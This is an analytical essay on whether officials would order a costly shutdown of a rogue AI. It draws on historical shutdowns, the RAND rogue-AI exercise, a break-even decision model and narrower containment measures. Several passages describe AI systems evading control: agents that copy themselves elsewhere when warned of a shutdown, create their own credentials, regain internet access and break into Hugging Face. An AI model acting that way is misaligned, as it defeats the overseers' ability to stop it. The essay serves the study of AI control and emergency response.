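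Airlines canceled about 100,000 flights in a week. Their trade group, the International Air Transport Association, estimated that they lost $1.7 billion in revenue. European law also required them to feed and house stranded passengers. Reopening the airspace required only agreement on how much ash an engine could tolerate, not repairs. Airlines ran test flights and said publicly that the ban was excessive. On April 20, after engine makers accepted a limit, British regulators allowed flights through thin ash. Scientists who later examined the particles found them unusually sharp and concluded that the concern had been well founded.

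The FAA took much longer to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air MAX crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the plane keep flying. In December, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA said on March 12 that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes.

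The agency had held that power all along. Lifting the order was much harder than issuing it, because Boeing had to redesign the software and the FAA had to approve both the changes and new pilot training. That took 20 months. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines.

California's utilities decide when to cut power to prevent wildfires, under rules set by a state regulator. In October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) warned customers that strong, dry winds were coming and, two to three days later, began cutting power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses. Michael Wara, an energy researcher at Stanford, estimated that the outage could cost as much as $2.5 billion. Customers bore nearly all of the cost, and PG&E later gave them $86 million in bill credits. When the winds dropped, crews had to inspect the lines before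 restoring power, and some customers waited until October 12.

Bangladesh's government cut the country off from the internet on the evening of July 18, 2024, two days after the first deaths in student protests. A 2001 law allowed it to suspend telecommunications, but officials gave the orders orally and told the public that a fire at a data center had caused the outage. An inquiry under the next government rejected that explanation. Although reconnecting people was technically easy, the government did not start restoring broadband until July 23 and mobile data until July 28. By then it had imposed a curfew, and exporters were complaining that they could not reach their customers. The head of the foreign investors' chamber of commerce put the combined cost of the unrest, curfew and blackout at $10 billion, but nobody has convincingly separated out the blackout's share.

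### Conditions that go with speed

| Decision | Time from warning to order | Was the danger in plain view? | Was stopping the default? | Who bore most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | 77 minutes | Yes | No | Airlines, then taxpayers |
| European airspace, 2010 | About a day and a half | Partly: satellites showed the ash, but no airliner had crashed | Yes | Airlines and passengers |
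| Boeing 737 MAX in the US, 2019 | 135 days from the first crash, 3 from the second | Mainly after the second crash | No | Boeing and airlines |
| California power, 2019 | Two to three days | No, only a forecast | Partly: the company had written criteria | Customers |
| Bangladesh internet, 2024 | Two days | Yes | No | Businesses and the public |

Hesitation does not explain all of these intervals. The ash took about a day to drift to Britain, and PG&E had no reason to cut the power before the wind rose.

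In all five cases, officials already had the legal authority to order the shutdown, and most of the cost fell on others. Both conditions probably make officials quicker to act, but these cases can't confirm that because both conditions were present in every one.

The FAA's decisions after the two MAX crashes make a more informative comparison, because the agency had the same powers both times and a grounding would have hurt the same companies. By December 2018 it had an alarming estimate of the risk, but it grounded the model only after a second plane had crashed and other governments had grounded it. The second crash seems to have influenced officials more than the risk estimate did. Cost may not fully explain the earlier delay, since the FAA also expected its instructions to pilots to reduce the risk until Boeing fixed the software.

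That is discouraging for AI, where the early evidence of a rogue model might be a calculation of this kind. Investigators might have suspicious logs and an estimated 10% chance that a model had escaped, but no visible damage yet.

PG&E also made different choices in two similar situations. In November 2018, it warned customers that it might cut their power, then decided the weather didn't justify a shutoff. On November 8, one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and pushed the company into bankruptcy. PG&E said its shutoff plan would not have covered that line, so cutting power as planned might not have prevented the fire. Less than a year later, the company ordered the largest preventive outage in California's history.

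The company's incentives explain much of this change. Under California law, a utility can owe billions of dollars for a fire its equipment starts, even if it was not negligent, while its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. PG&E therefore had more to fear from a missed emergency than from a false alarm, whereas the argument that cost deters shutdowns depends on the decision-maker having the opposite incentive. PG&E did face blame for the October outage, and the state regulator fined it $106 million, less credits already paid, for its handling of that autumn's shutoffs. But the regulator mostly objected to poor warnings and a website that crashed, and the fine was tiny compared with the company's fire liabilities.

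A default of stopping had the clearest effect in Europe, where guidance already said to avoid ash, so officials didn't have to weigh $1.7 billion in lost revenue before closing the airspace. Airlines raised the cost afterward, when they had to persuade regulators to reopen it. Pressure to lift the US order against Anthropic's models likewise grew after users had lost access. A default of stopping could therefore prevent a late shutdown, but it might also cause more unnecessary ones, followed by hurried decisions to end them.

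### Shutdowns that nobody ordered

Five completed shutdowns provide little evidence of how often officials consider a shutdown but decide against it. When they decide against one and nothing goes wrong, there is rarely an inquiry, so researchers may never learn that it was considered. A list of shutdown orders therefore overstates officials' willingness to order them.

The refusals that do become public have the opposite bias. Congress obtained the FAA's December 2018 analysis because a second plane had crashed, and people remember PG&E's canceled shutoff because of the Camp Fire. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the difficulty of stopping an AI in time, describes a milder case. NASA left its Artemis I moon rocket outdoors as a storm approached in November 2022 because moving it indoors would have significantly delayed the launch. According to the essay, managers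 kept convincing themselves that the forecast was acceptable until it was too late to move the rocket. The storm caused only minor damage, and the rocket launched successfully six days later. The decision may still have been reckless, but far fewer people would cite it as a warning than if the storm had wrecked the rocket.

Since 2018, California's regulator has required utilities to report each preventive power shutoff, as well as each time they warned customers of one but didn't carry it out. The reports are only a partial record of the shutoffs utilities decided against, but they let researchers compare the two kinds of decision under similar weather. No comparable record exists for AI. If developers and officials had to record every time they seriously considered stopping a model, including when they left it running, researchers would have much better evidence about whether cost deters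 them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Sliney could clear the airspace because controllers could reach every pilot by radio, and every pilot knew how to land. AI has no comparable command center and "no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). To stop GPT-4, an older model, OpenAI would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several separate services for programmers, in more than one data center, according to the essay on misbehaving AI.

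An AI shutdown differs from an airspace closure over volcanic ash because a capable AI system might react to the order and copy itself to other computers. PG&E could safely announce its planned power shutoffs days ahead so that hospitals could test their generators. Two days' notice of an AI shutdown would also help hospitals prepare, but it could give the system two days to move. Officials might therefore have to choose between reducing the cost of the order and improving its chance of success.

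Aviation officials could also identify every plane, because each MAX has a registration number and an owner, so airlines could ground the whole fleet within hours. A copied AI model is harder to find, since it may be on a machine whose owner doesn't know it is there.

A shutdown aimed at a lost model might have no clear end, unlike shutdowns that can end when the wind drops, the ash thins or engineers have tested a repaired plane. Officials would have to weigh the possible harm against a cost that kept growing, which could make them slower to order the shutdown than any of the five cases suggests.

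The Bangladeshi shutdown is the closest to an AI shutdown in one respect, because it stopped a general-purpose service that banks, factories and families all used. But Bangladesh's leaders were protecting their own hold on power from protesters, which is a much stronger personal motive than most officials would have for stopping a suspicious model.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND ran its rogue-AI exercise, the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in four two-hour sessions over two months starting in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Every player in one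 session had government experience, but only one of the twelve in another did.

The exercise has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, players learn that AI agents carried out the attacks on their own. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

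In all four sessions, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it. They didn't embrace a general shutdown, which they doubted the United States could carry out, and asked instead for ways to turn off the riskiest systems. But they didn't know which systems those were, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to identify specific systems to disconnect. After learning that AI agents were responsible for the attack, players discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

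Players held back from some decisions because they didn't know who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they couldn't do both. But they thought isolating data centers that might be compromised made sense whoever was responsible.

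Players also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and they said this uncertainty would push them toward more aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. Uncertainty may lead officials to wait for proof when they doubt that an emergency exists, but it gives them a reason to hurry when they have seen one attack and fear another. The argument that officials would wait because the harm is uncertain leaves out the second case.

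The players expected the emergency measures they favored to have significant social and economic side effects, but they couldn't say how large these would be and asked for estimates. Those who wanted plans for targeted shutdowns hoped to avoid catastrophic effects on the public. RAND doesn't report that anyone rejected a shutdown because it would cost too much. Cost seems to have influenced what players wanted to shut down more than whether they were willing to shut anything down.

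This is weak evidence about a broad inference shutdown, however. The players mostly discussed robots, vehicles and control systems, not cloud-hosted AI models that millions of businesses use. People had also died before the first discussion began, so the players never had to decide what to do about a model that was only under suspicion. By the second turn, they thought much of the country's critical infrastructure might already be hard to recover. Shutting down a system that has already failed costs little, so the decision would be easier than if the system were still working.

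### A global internet shutdown

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. One option is to shut down the global internet so that copies of the AI could no longer spread or coordinate.

Vermeer concludes that doing this without preparation would cause "massive economic harm" and significant harm to people's well-being. Industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces all depend on the internet. The harm would depend on which functions failed and for how long. He gives no figure in dollars or lives, so his conclusion can't be added to the estimates for closing US data centers.

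He is almost as doubtful that a shutdown would work, and he considers three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Large network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. If all the biggest did so at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when saved copies of the records expired. An AI that used numerical addresses directly might hardly notice.
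- **Cutting physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection is physically impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organize that work without the internet.

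An official might refuse to shut down the internet without giving in to economic pressure. Refusing is reasonable even for someone who cares only about the public, because the shutdown would do enormous damage and probably fail. Researchers would therefore learn little about deterrence from officials' reluctance to order one. They would learn more from reluctance to isolate a single suspect data center, because that would do less damage and be more likely to work.

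Vermeer deliberately leaves such local measures, including cutting power to data centers, out of his assessment, though he mentions that authorities might prefer a power cut to a more destructive attack. He thinks planning in advance with companies and other governments could make local, regional and national responses possible, so that nobody would have to attempt a global one. The RAND players asked for much the same thing, and Gruetzemacher's plan for AI emergencies also stresses preparation, but these sources aren't independent of Vermeer. He helped write the report on the RAND exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed his paper.

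### What role-play can show about real officials

After two hours, the players in the exercise had no list of systems to unplug, no estimate of the side effects and no agreed way to reach the companies involved. Real officials would probably have the same gaps, since several players had done similar jobs.

The players' recommendations may not show whether real officials would give the order. No player could lose an election, face a lawsuit or watch a hospital run out of medicine because of what they recommended, which probably made them more willing to accept damage than real officials would be. They were also advising an imaginary president, and an adviser can recommend a drastic step knowing that someone else has to take responsibility for it. But the players had only two hours and no staff of their own, so they may have asked for more information when a fully briefed official would have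 decided.

RAND asked players to represent their department's interests but didn't require them to behave as any real secretary would. Its researchers compiled the results from notes on the discussions, looking for the issues, capabilities and plans that came up. They didn't publish votes or measure how long each group took to recommend a shutdown. They also changed the scenario slightly between sessions, which makes the groups harder to compare.

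Researchers can run crisis games as randomized experiments. CSIS, a Washington think tank, did this in early 2023 for *Algorithmic Stability*, varying how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The players each had at least ten years of national security experience. The same method could test whether cost deters a shutdown. Researchers could give every group the same evidence about a suspected rogue model, tell some that stopping it would cost $350 million a day and others $64 billion, and compare how many ordered a shutdown and how soon.

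RAND has discussed running the scenario again, perhaps with players who can trace the attack quickly or whose critical infrastructure is better protected. Comparing those sessions with the first four could help distinguish the effect of doubts about who was responsible from the effect of fear of the damage. The comparison would be more convincing if RAND assigned players to versions at random, since junior analysts and former deputy secretaries might disagree about a shutdown whatever the scenario.

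## When a shutdown is worth its cost: a decision model

The players in RAND's exercise wanted to know how much damage their emergency measures would do. They would also have needed to know how likely the emergency was to be real and how much harm a shutdown would prevent, because a shutdown costing $70 billion is worth ordering in some emergencies but not in others. A short calculation can combine all three. It can also show when officials should wait for better evidence, and why an official who fears blame might wait much longer than they should.

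### The break-even probability

The calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the emergency is real
- L, the loss if nobody does anything, with deaths and injuries priced in dollars
- e, the share of that loss a shutdown would avert
- c, the cost of the shutdown per day
- d, its length in days

If officials never act, the expected loss is p·L. If they order a shutdown now, they pay c·d whether or not the emergency is real, and in a real one they also suffer the part of L that the shutdown fails to avert. Their expected loss is then c·d + p·(1 − e)·L. Acting is better than never acting when

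p·e·L > c·d

so the break-even probability is

c·d / (e·L)

Suppose a shutdown costs $10 billion a day, lasts seven days and prevents half the damage from an emergency. The total cost is $70 billion. If the emergency would do $10 trillion of damage, the shutdown prevents $5 trillion, so it is worth ordering if the chance that the emergency is real is above 1.4%. If the emergency would do $200 billion of damage, the shutdown prevents only $100 billion, and officials should be at least 70% sure the emergency is real. The $10 billion figure is illustrative, but it is close to the low estimate of $11 billion a day for closing US general-purpose data centers.

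| Loss if nobody acts | Break-even if the shutdown averts 10% | If it averts 50% | If it averts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Never worth it | 70% | 39% |
| $1 trillion | 70% | 14% | 7.8% |
| $10 trillion | 7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

An e of 0.5 may be optimistic. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the case for an off switch assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, and the shutdown averted all of the harm when all three held, e would be about 0.5. If each had a 50% chance, e would be about 0.13.

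The decision model also needs a strict definition of a real emergency, because an AI model that escapes will not necessarily do $10 trillion of damage. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes earlier economic work for assuming, without examining its incentives, that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals will harm humans. Harm from less capable systems should not be taken for granted either. If investigators see a 10% chance that a model has escaped and a 5% chance that an escaped copy would cause $10 trillion of damage, p is only 0.5%, below the break-even probability of 1.4%.

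### Waiting a day for better evidence

Officials can also wait. Assume that investigators will know for certain tomorrow whether the emergency is real, but that a shutdown ordered then would avert a smaller share of the loss, e₁ instead of e₀. Waiting saves the whole cost of the shutdown if the alarm is false. If the alarm is true, the delay adds L·(e₀ − e₁) to the damage. Waiting is therefore better when

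(1 − p)·c·d > p·L·(e₀ − e₁)

With a 5% chance of a $10 trillion emergency, waiting a day saves an expected $66.5 billion, but each 0.01 drop in e caused by the delay adds $5 billion to the expected damage. Officials should therefore wait if the delay lowers e by less than about 0.13 and act now if it lowers e by more. A drop of 0.2, for example, would add $100 billion.

For some systems, a day is far too long to wait. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of who may halt AI agents, describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

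The comparison so far assumes that a shutdown ordered on a false alarm lasts all seven days. But if investigators will have the answer tomorrow, officials could order the shutdown today and lift it tomorrow if the alarm is false. A false alarm then costs c instead of c·d, or $10 billion instead of $70 billion, and waiting saves an expected $9.5 billion. Waiting is still better if delay lowers e by 0.01, which adds $5 billion of damage, but a drop of 0.02 would be enough to make acting today better.

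If officials can lift the order early, the break-even probability for ordering a shutdown also falls, because the shutdown lasts the full week only in a real emergency. For the $200 billion emergency, the break-even probability drops from 70% to 25%.

These savings depend on a quick restart. If data centers needed five days to recover, a one-day closure would cost as much as 3.5 days of full closure, and in the first case waiting would again save far more than it lost. Investigators would also need a way to clear the suspect model while it was switched off.

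It is also optimistic to assume that conclusive evidence will arrive within a day. If the investigation will only move the estimate from 5% to either 3% or 8%, waiting achieves nothing, because officials should act at either figure. The decisive report may also be delayed repeatedly. Each delay seems small, but ten that each lower e by 0.01 add $50 billion to the expected damage.

### What the official stands to lose

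An official may care less about the country's losses than about blame. Call the blame for a false alarm F and the blame for a missed emergency M. Ordering a shutdown risks (1 − p)·F, and leaving the machines on risks p·M, so the official acts only when

p > F / (F + M)

The same rule applies to many choices where either option could be a mistake. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order or out of sequence. If one mistake is twice as bad as the other, the decision-maker should be two-thirds sure before risking the worse one. An official who expected twice as much blame for a false alarm as for a missed emergency would wait to order a shutdown until p was above 67%.

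Even an official who expected equal blame for a false alarm and a missed emergency would wait until the probability of an emergency reached 50% before ordering a shutdown, while the break-even probability for society might be 1.4%. The official's threshold would fall to 1.4% only if a missed emergency brought roughly 70 times as much blame as a false alarm. That is hard to arrange, because losing the job is close to the worst personal consequence of either mistake.

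The official is worse off if a successful shutdown looks like a false alarm. If people blamed the official for every shutdown, justified or not, the official would act only when p was above F/M. If F and M were equal, p would have to be above 1, so the official would never order a shutdown.

Blame can also distort the choice between acting now and waiting. In the $10 trillion example, society should act at once if a day's delay lowers e by 0.2. But if the blame for a late order is proportional to the harm it failed to avert, the official compares 0.95F with 0.01M and acts at once only if M is more than 95 times F.

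Nobody has measured F or M, so the model doesn't prove that officials behave this way. US officials took Anthropic's models offline about a day after Amazon's warning, which suggests that they expected little blame for a false alarm or a lot of blame for a missed threat. Blame can also make people act too readily. For a $200 billion emergency, society's break-even probability is 70%, so an official who faced equal blame for either mistake would order a shutdown too soon. PG&E's liability for fires gave it a similar incentive to shut off power.

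### Repeated false alarms

If officials followed the break-even rule and always acted at exactly 1.4%, they would order about 70 unnecessary shutdowns for every necessary one. The AI researcher Katja Grace accepts this kind of arithmetic on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, reasoning that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it. But 70 week-long shutdowns would stop a country's computers for more than a year. No country would put up with that, so officials can't apply the rule to each alarm in isolation.

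An alarm can catch most failures and still do more harm than good, as a robotics study shows. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated a monitor that stops a robot and restarts its task when it seems to be failing. With one robot-control model, the monitor caught 88% of failures but also interrupted 7.25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Stopping was worthwhile only if that rate was no more than about 1%. The 1% figure doesn't carry over to national shutdowns, which cost far more than a wasted or failed robot run. But the same reasoning applies, so it is important to check that an alarm's false-alarm rate is low enough before tying an expensive response to it.

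False alarms might also make later orders less effective. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modified a standard model of weather warnings so that fewer people comply as false alarms become more common, which changes the best threshold for issuing a warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real $10 trillion AI emergency later, and a false alarm now would lower e by 0.1 in that emergency because companies would obey more slowly. The false alarm then adds an expected cost of $100 billion, more than the shutdown itself costs. Counting it raises today's break-even probability from 1.4% to 3.3%.

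Researchers disagree about whether people respond this way. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the effect, told Nautilus that a lot of research hints that too many false alarms make people reluctant to respond. In a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) writes that a single false alarm usually doesn't have this effect if the public understands why it happened. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian fire research center Bushfire CRC, describes warning fatigue as conventional wisdom that people take for granted. This research is mostly about people deciding whether to heed a warning. An AI developer facing prosecution has less choice, though it could still go to court or lobby for an exemption.

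Officials could limit the damage by stating, when they give the order, how likely it is that the emergency is real. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although a wolf should appear after only about one in twenty such warnings. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people made better, though still not optimal, decisions when they received probabilities instead of a single best guess. If officials published their estimate, a later inquiry could also judge them on that, which would be fairer than judging them on whether the emergency turned out to be real.

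### Triggers, legal protection and compensation

Governments could reduce the blame for a false alarm by agreeing in advance on what should trigger a shutdown, so that officials could defend the decision by pointing to the rule they followed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes rules of this kind for a single deployed model. If the model has operated beyond what its safeguards can handle and has caused losses, the system must halt it, audit what it did and keep it off until the safeguards have been validated. If technical or operational dependencies prevent a safe shutdown, the system must make one possible again before the model takes any more safety-relevant actions.

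Ordering a shutdown only after losses occur would be too late against a fast-spreading system, but acting on earlier signs would cause more false alarms. A fixed probability threshold would also go out of date. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that an alarm threshold is an economic quantity that has to change with the stakes. If growing dependence on AI doubled the cost of a shutdown, the break-even probability would double too, so a government would do better to agree on the formula and keep updating the figures. This may not happen in time, as Barnett and colleagues suspect that governments may need to experience an emergency before they take such planning seriously.

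Legal protection for officials who act in good faith would lower F directly, but it could lower it too much. If blame starts out equal, a 90% cut in F lowers the official's threshold from 50% to about 9%. A 99% cut lowers it to 1%, which is below society's threshold of 1.4%, so the official would sometimes order shutdowns that cost more than they were expected to save. In practice, legal protection would remove only part of F, because voters could still punish a minister who can't be sued.

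Compensating businesses moves the cost of a shutdown to taxpayers, as when Congress compensated the airlines in 2001, without reducing the total cost to society. It also leaves fewer companies angry with the official who ordered the shutdown. If the money came out of the official's own budget, though, compensation could make the official more reluctant to order one. Full compensation would also give companies less reason to maintain a fallback, which would make the next shutdown more expensive.

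### Pricing a loss of control

The break-even probability depends heavily on L, and estimates of L are rough. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviews 130 works and identifies 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates range from $3 billion, for an AI that steals from financial systems, to $543.5 trillion, for human extinction. Six of the eight scenarios short of extinction cost more than $2 trillion, so $10 trillion is not an unusual figure in this literature. However, these are only scenarios that researchers have described, and the playbook does not estimate how likely they are.

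In one scenario, a security AI locks administrators out of their systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost at $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion by scaling up the damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole United States. For a $70 billion shutdown that averts half the loss, the break-even probability would then range from 0.6% to 11%. The lower estimate in their blackout scenario is misprinted as $0.82 billion and should be $0.82 trillion.

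The value placed on a life makes an even larger difference. The playbook puts the cost of a pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity at $120 trillion by valuing each life at $50,000. US agencies typically use about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, the deaths of 30% of Americans alone would come to roughly $1,000 trillion.

One of the 12 estimates shouldn't be used for L. The playbook estimates a cost of $16.7 trillion for a scenario in which people shut down an AI-run production network and then suffer decades of economic dislocation. That is largely the cost of shutting the network down, so it belongs with c·d. Using it as L would count the cost of a shutdown as a loss that a shutdown prevents.

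### Spending on AI risk and spending on a shutdown

Economists have also asked how much a country should pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US output per person. In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

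s / (1 − s) = η·δ·V

where δ is the extinction risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 1% for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η, the right side is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of its output.

In Jones's fuller baseline calculation, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, converts Jones's lower figure of at least 1% of GDP to more than $310 billion a year.

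That sum would pay for a month of shutdown at $10 billion a day, but Jones's result doesn't justify ordering one. The spending in his model steadily reduces the total risk over a decade, whereas a shutdown responds to one suspected incident and averts nothing if the alarm is false. The runs in which the optimal spending is zero are more relevant, because they show that a measure that doesn't work isn't worth funding even when the value placed on life is high.

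Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount. The pandemic response is weak evidence that officials would accept a costly AI shutdown, because individuals chose to limit much of their own activity and the disease was visibly killing people.

His value of life does imply an enormous L in the worst case. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A $70 billion shutdown that averted half of that loss would break even at a probability of about 1 in 24,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. But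 no investigator can tell a 1-in-24,000 chance from a 1-in-a-million chance, so with L this large, almost any unexplained log entry could seem to justify closing the country's data centers.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

An official could object that nobody can estimate p or e in the few hours available. There have been no rogue-AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and researchers disagree about the basic risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual reasons for thinking AI agents would be hard to shut down before a catastrophe need substantial further assumptions and evidence. If he is right, a catastrophe is less likely, which weakens the case for a shutdown, but a shutdown is also more likely to work, which strengthens it. Officials may also have more time to decide.

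An official who declines to estimate p and leaves the machines running is still acting as if p were below the break-even probability. The official only needs to judge whether p is above or below that threshold. Staff can estimate in advance the cost of a shutdown and the losses in several kinds of emergency, which leaves less to work out during the crisis.

This reply works only when all reasonable guesses fall on the same side of the break-even. Suppose advisers put p between 0.5% and 20%, and e between 0.1 and 0.7. For a $70 billion shutdown and a $10 trillion loss, the break-even probability is between 1% and 7%, depending on e. The advisers' guesses for p fall on both sides of that range, so the official can't use the model to decide. Advisers could easily be this uncertain in the first hours of an incident.

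A less costly order would make the decision easier. At $0.35 billion a day, the low estimate for stopping AI inference alone, seven working days would cost about $2.5 billion. If this order averted as much of the loss as the costlier one, the break-even probability would be at most 0.25%, and acting would be worthwhile even at the advisers' lowest guess.

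## Narrower measures: what each one spares and when it fails

Officials and companies have many options short of closing data centers, from suspending one customer's account to stopping nearly all AI except in hospitals and other essential services. A cheaper order makes an official's decision easier only if it still stops the suspect system. Most of these options work only if somebody knows where the system is running and controls the accounts or machines it uses.

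### From one account to nearly all AI

Suspending the account a suspect agent works under is the least disruptive option, since every other customer keeps the service. Some products allow an even narrower shutdown. Axios reports that the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account in an emergency. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. A developer should be able to suspend an account within minutes of deciding to, because its systems check the account on every request. But suspension won't stop an agent that also has access through an account nobody suspects. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, for example, creates new credentials for itself.

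A developer can instead leave the account open and turn off the model's tools. The model can still answer questions and draft text, but it can no longer run code, send email or make payments. A lawyer who uses it to draft contracts would hardly notice, while a shop whose agent issues refunds would lose the whole service. The developer can do this quickly if it runs the tools itself. The measure fails when the system acts through software the developer doesn't control. Often the customer's own software carries out the model's instructions, and the developer may not know what actions follow from the model's answers.

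Slowing a model down keeps every customer connected. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends this when an AI system acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The operator then slows the system, or holds back its output, until the overseers catch up. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and its reviewers can check 100, the operator would limit it to 100 an hour. The delay matters little for an overnight report but a lot for a customer on the phone. An operator that has built in a speed limit can apply it almost at once. Slowing the model won't help if a single action could do serious damage and the reviewers don't recognize it as harmful.

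When the fault seems to lie in one model, the developer can suspend it for everyone and move users to an older one, as Anthropic did within hours of the US order in June 2026. Every other model keeps running. This works only if the developer controls every copy, which is impossible once it has published the weights or someone has stolen them. The developer also has to identify every model involved. An internal research model did most of the damage in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Suspending only the research model would have left those agents running.

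A data center operator can disconnect a group of AI machines while the ordinary servers in the same building keep working. Customers whose models run on those machines lose them, including customers nobody suspects, but payment and medical record systems keep running. This might take minutes if the operator has an accurate record of which machines run AI and can cut their power or network connections separately. Otherwise, staff would have to trace cables and software during the emergency. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down clusters or cloud regions works only if the AI system depends on machines the authorities can reach, and wants responders to check this first.

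In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorization, Axios reports. Withholding the authorization would stop a chip even if officials didn't know where it was. But the measure wouldn't affect chips made without the feature, and the think tank says existing versions of the technology need to be made harder to get around.

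The widest of these measures is a general stop of AI inference with exemptions for essential services. Officials wouldn't need to know which machines run the suspect model, but they would need a list of the services to spare, and developers would need to be able to identify those customers. With the list ready, the order might take effect within hours. In June, even a limited group of US organizations waited two weeks to get one of Anthropic's models back. A general stop would miss any copy of the suspect model on a machine whose owner doesn't obey the order or inside an exempt service. Each exemption reduces the harm to the public but adds a place where the model could still be running. Officials could lower that risk by requiring exempt services to use an older model that nobody suspects.

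### OpenAI's repairs and pauses

OpenAI's handling of its own research agents in 2026 is the best-documented use of narrow measures against AI systems evading controls. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

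By July 8, agents had regained internet access, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on July 19, after a security alert. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know how significant this was, so they fixed a smaller problem than the one they had.

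That choice looks more like a failure to recognize the emergency than reluctance to accept the losses from a shutdown. The tests served no customers, so keeping them off for another week would have delayed some research without disrupting anyone's service. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how staff passed on and responded to early warnings.

OpenAI took wider measures once it understood what had happened. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, on the latest models it intended to release.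 Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI described the cost to its research as "great" but gave no figure.

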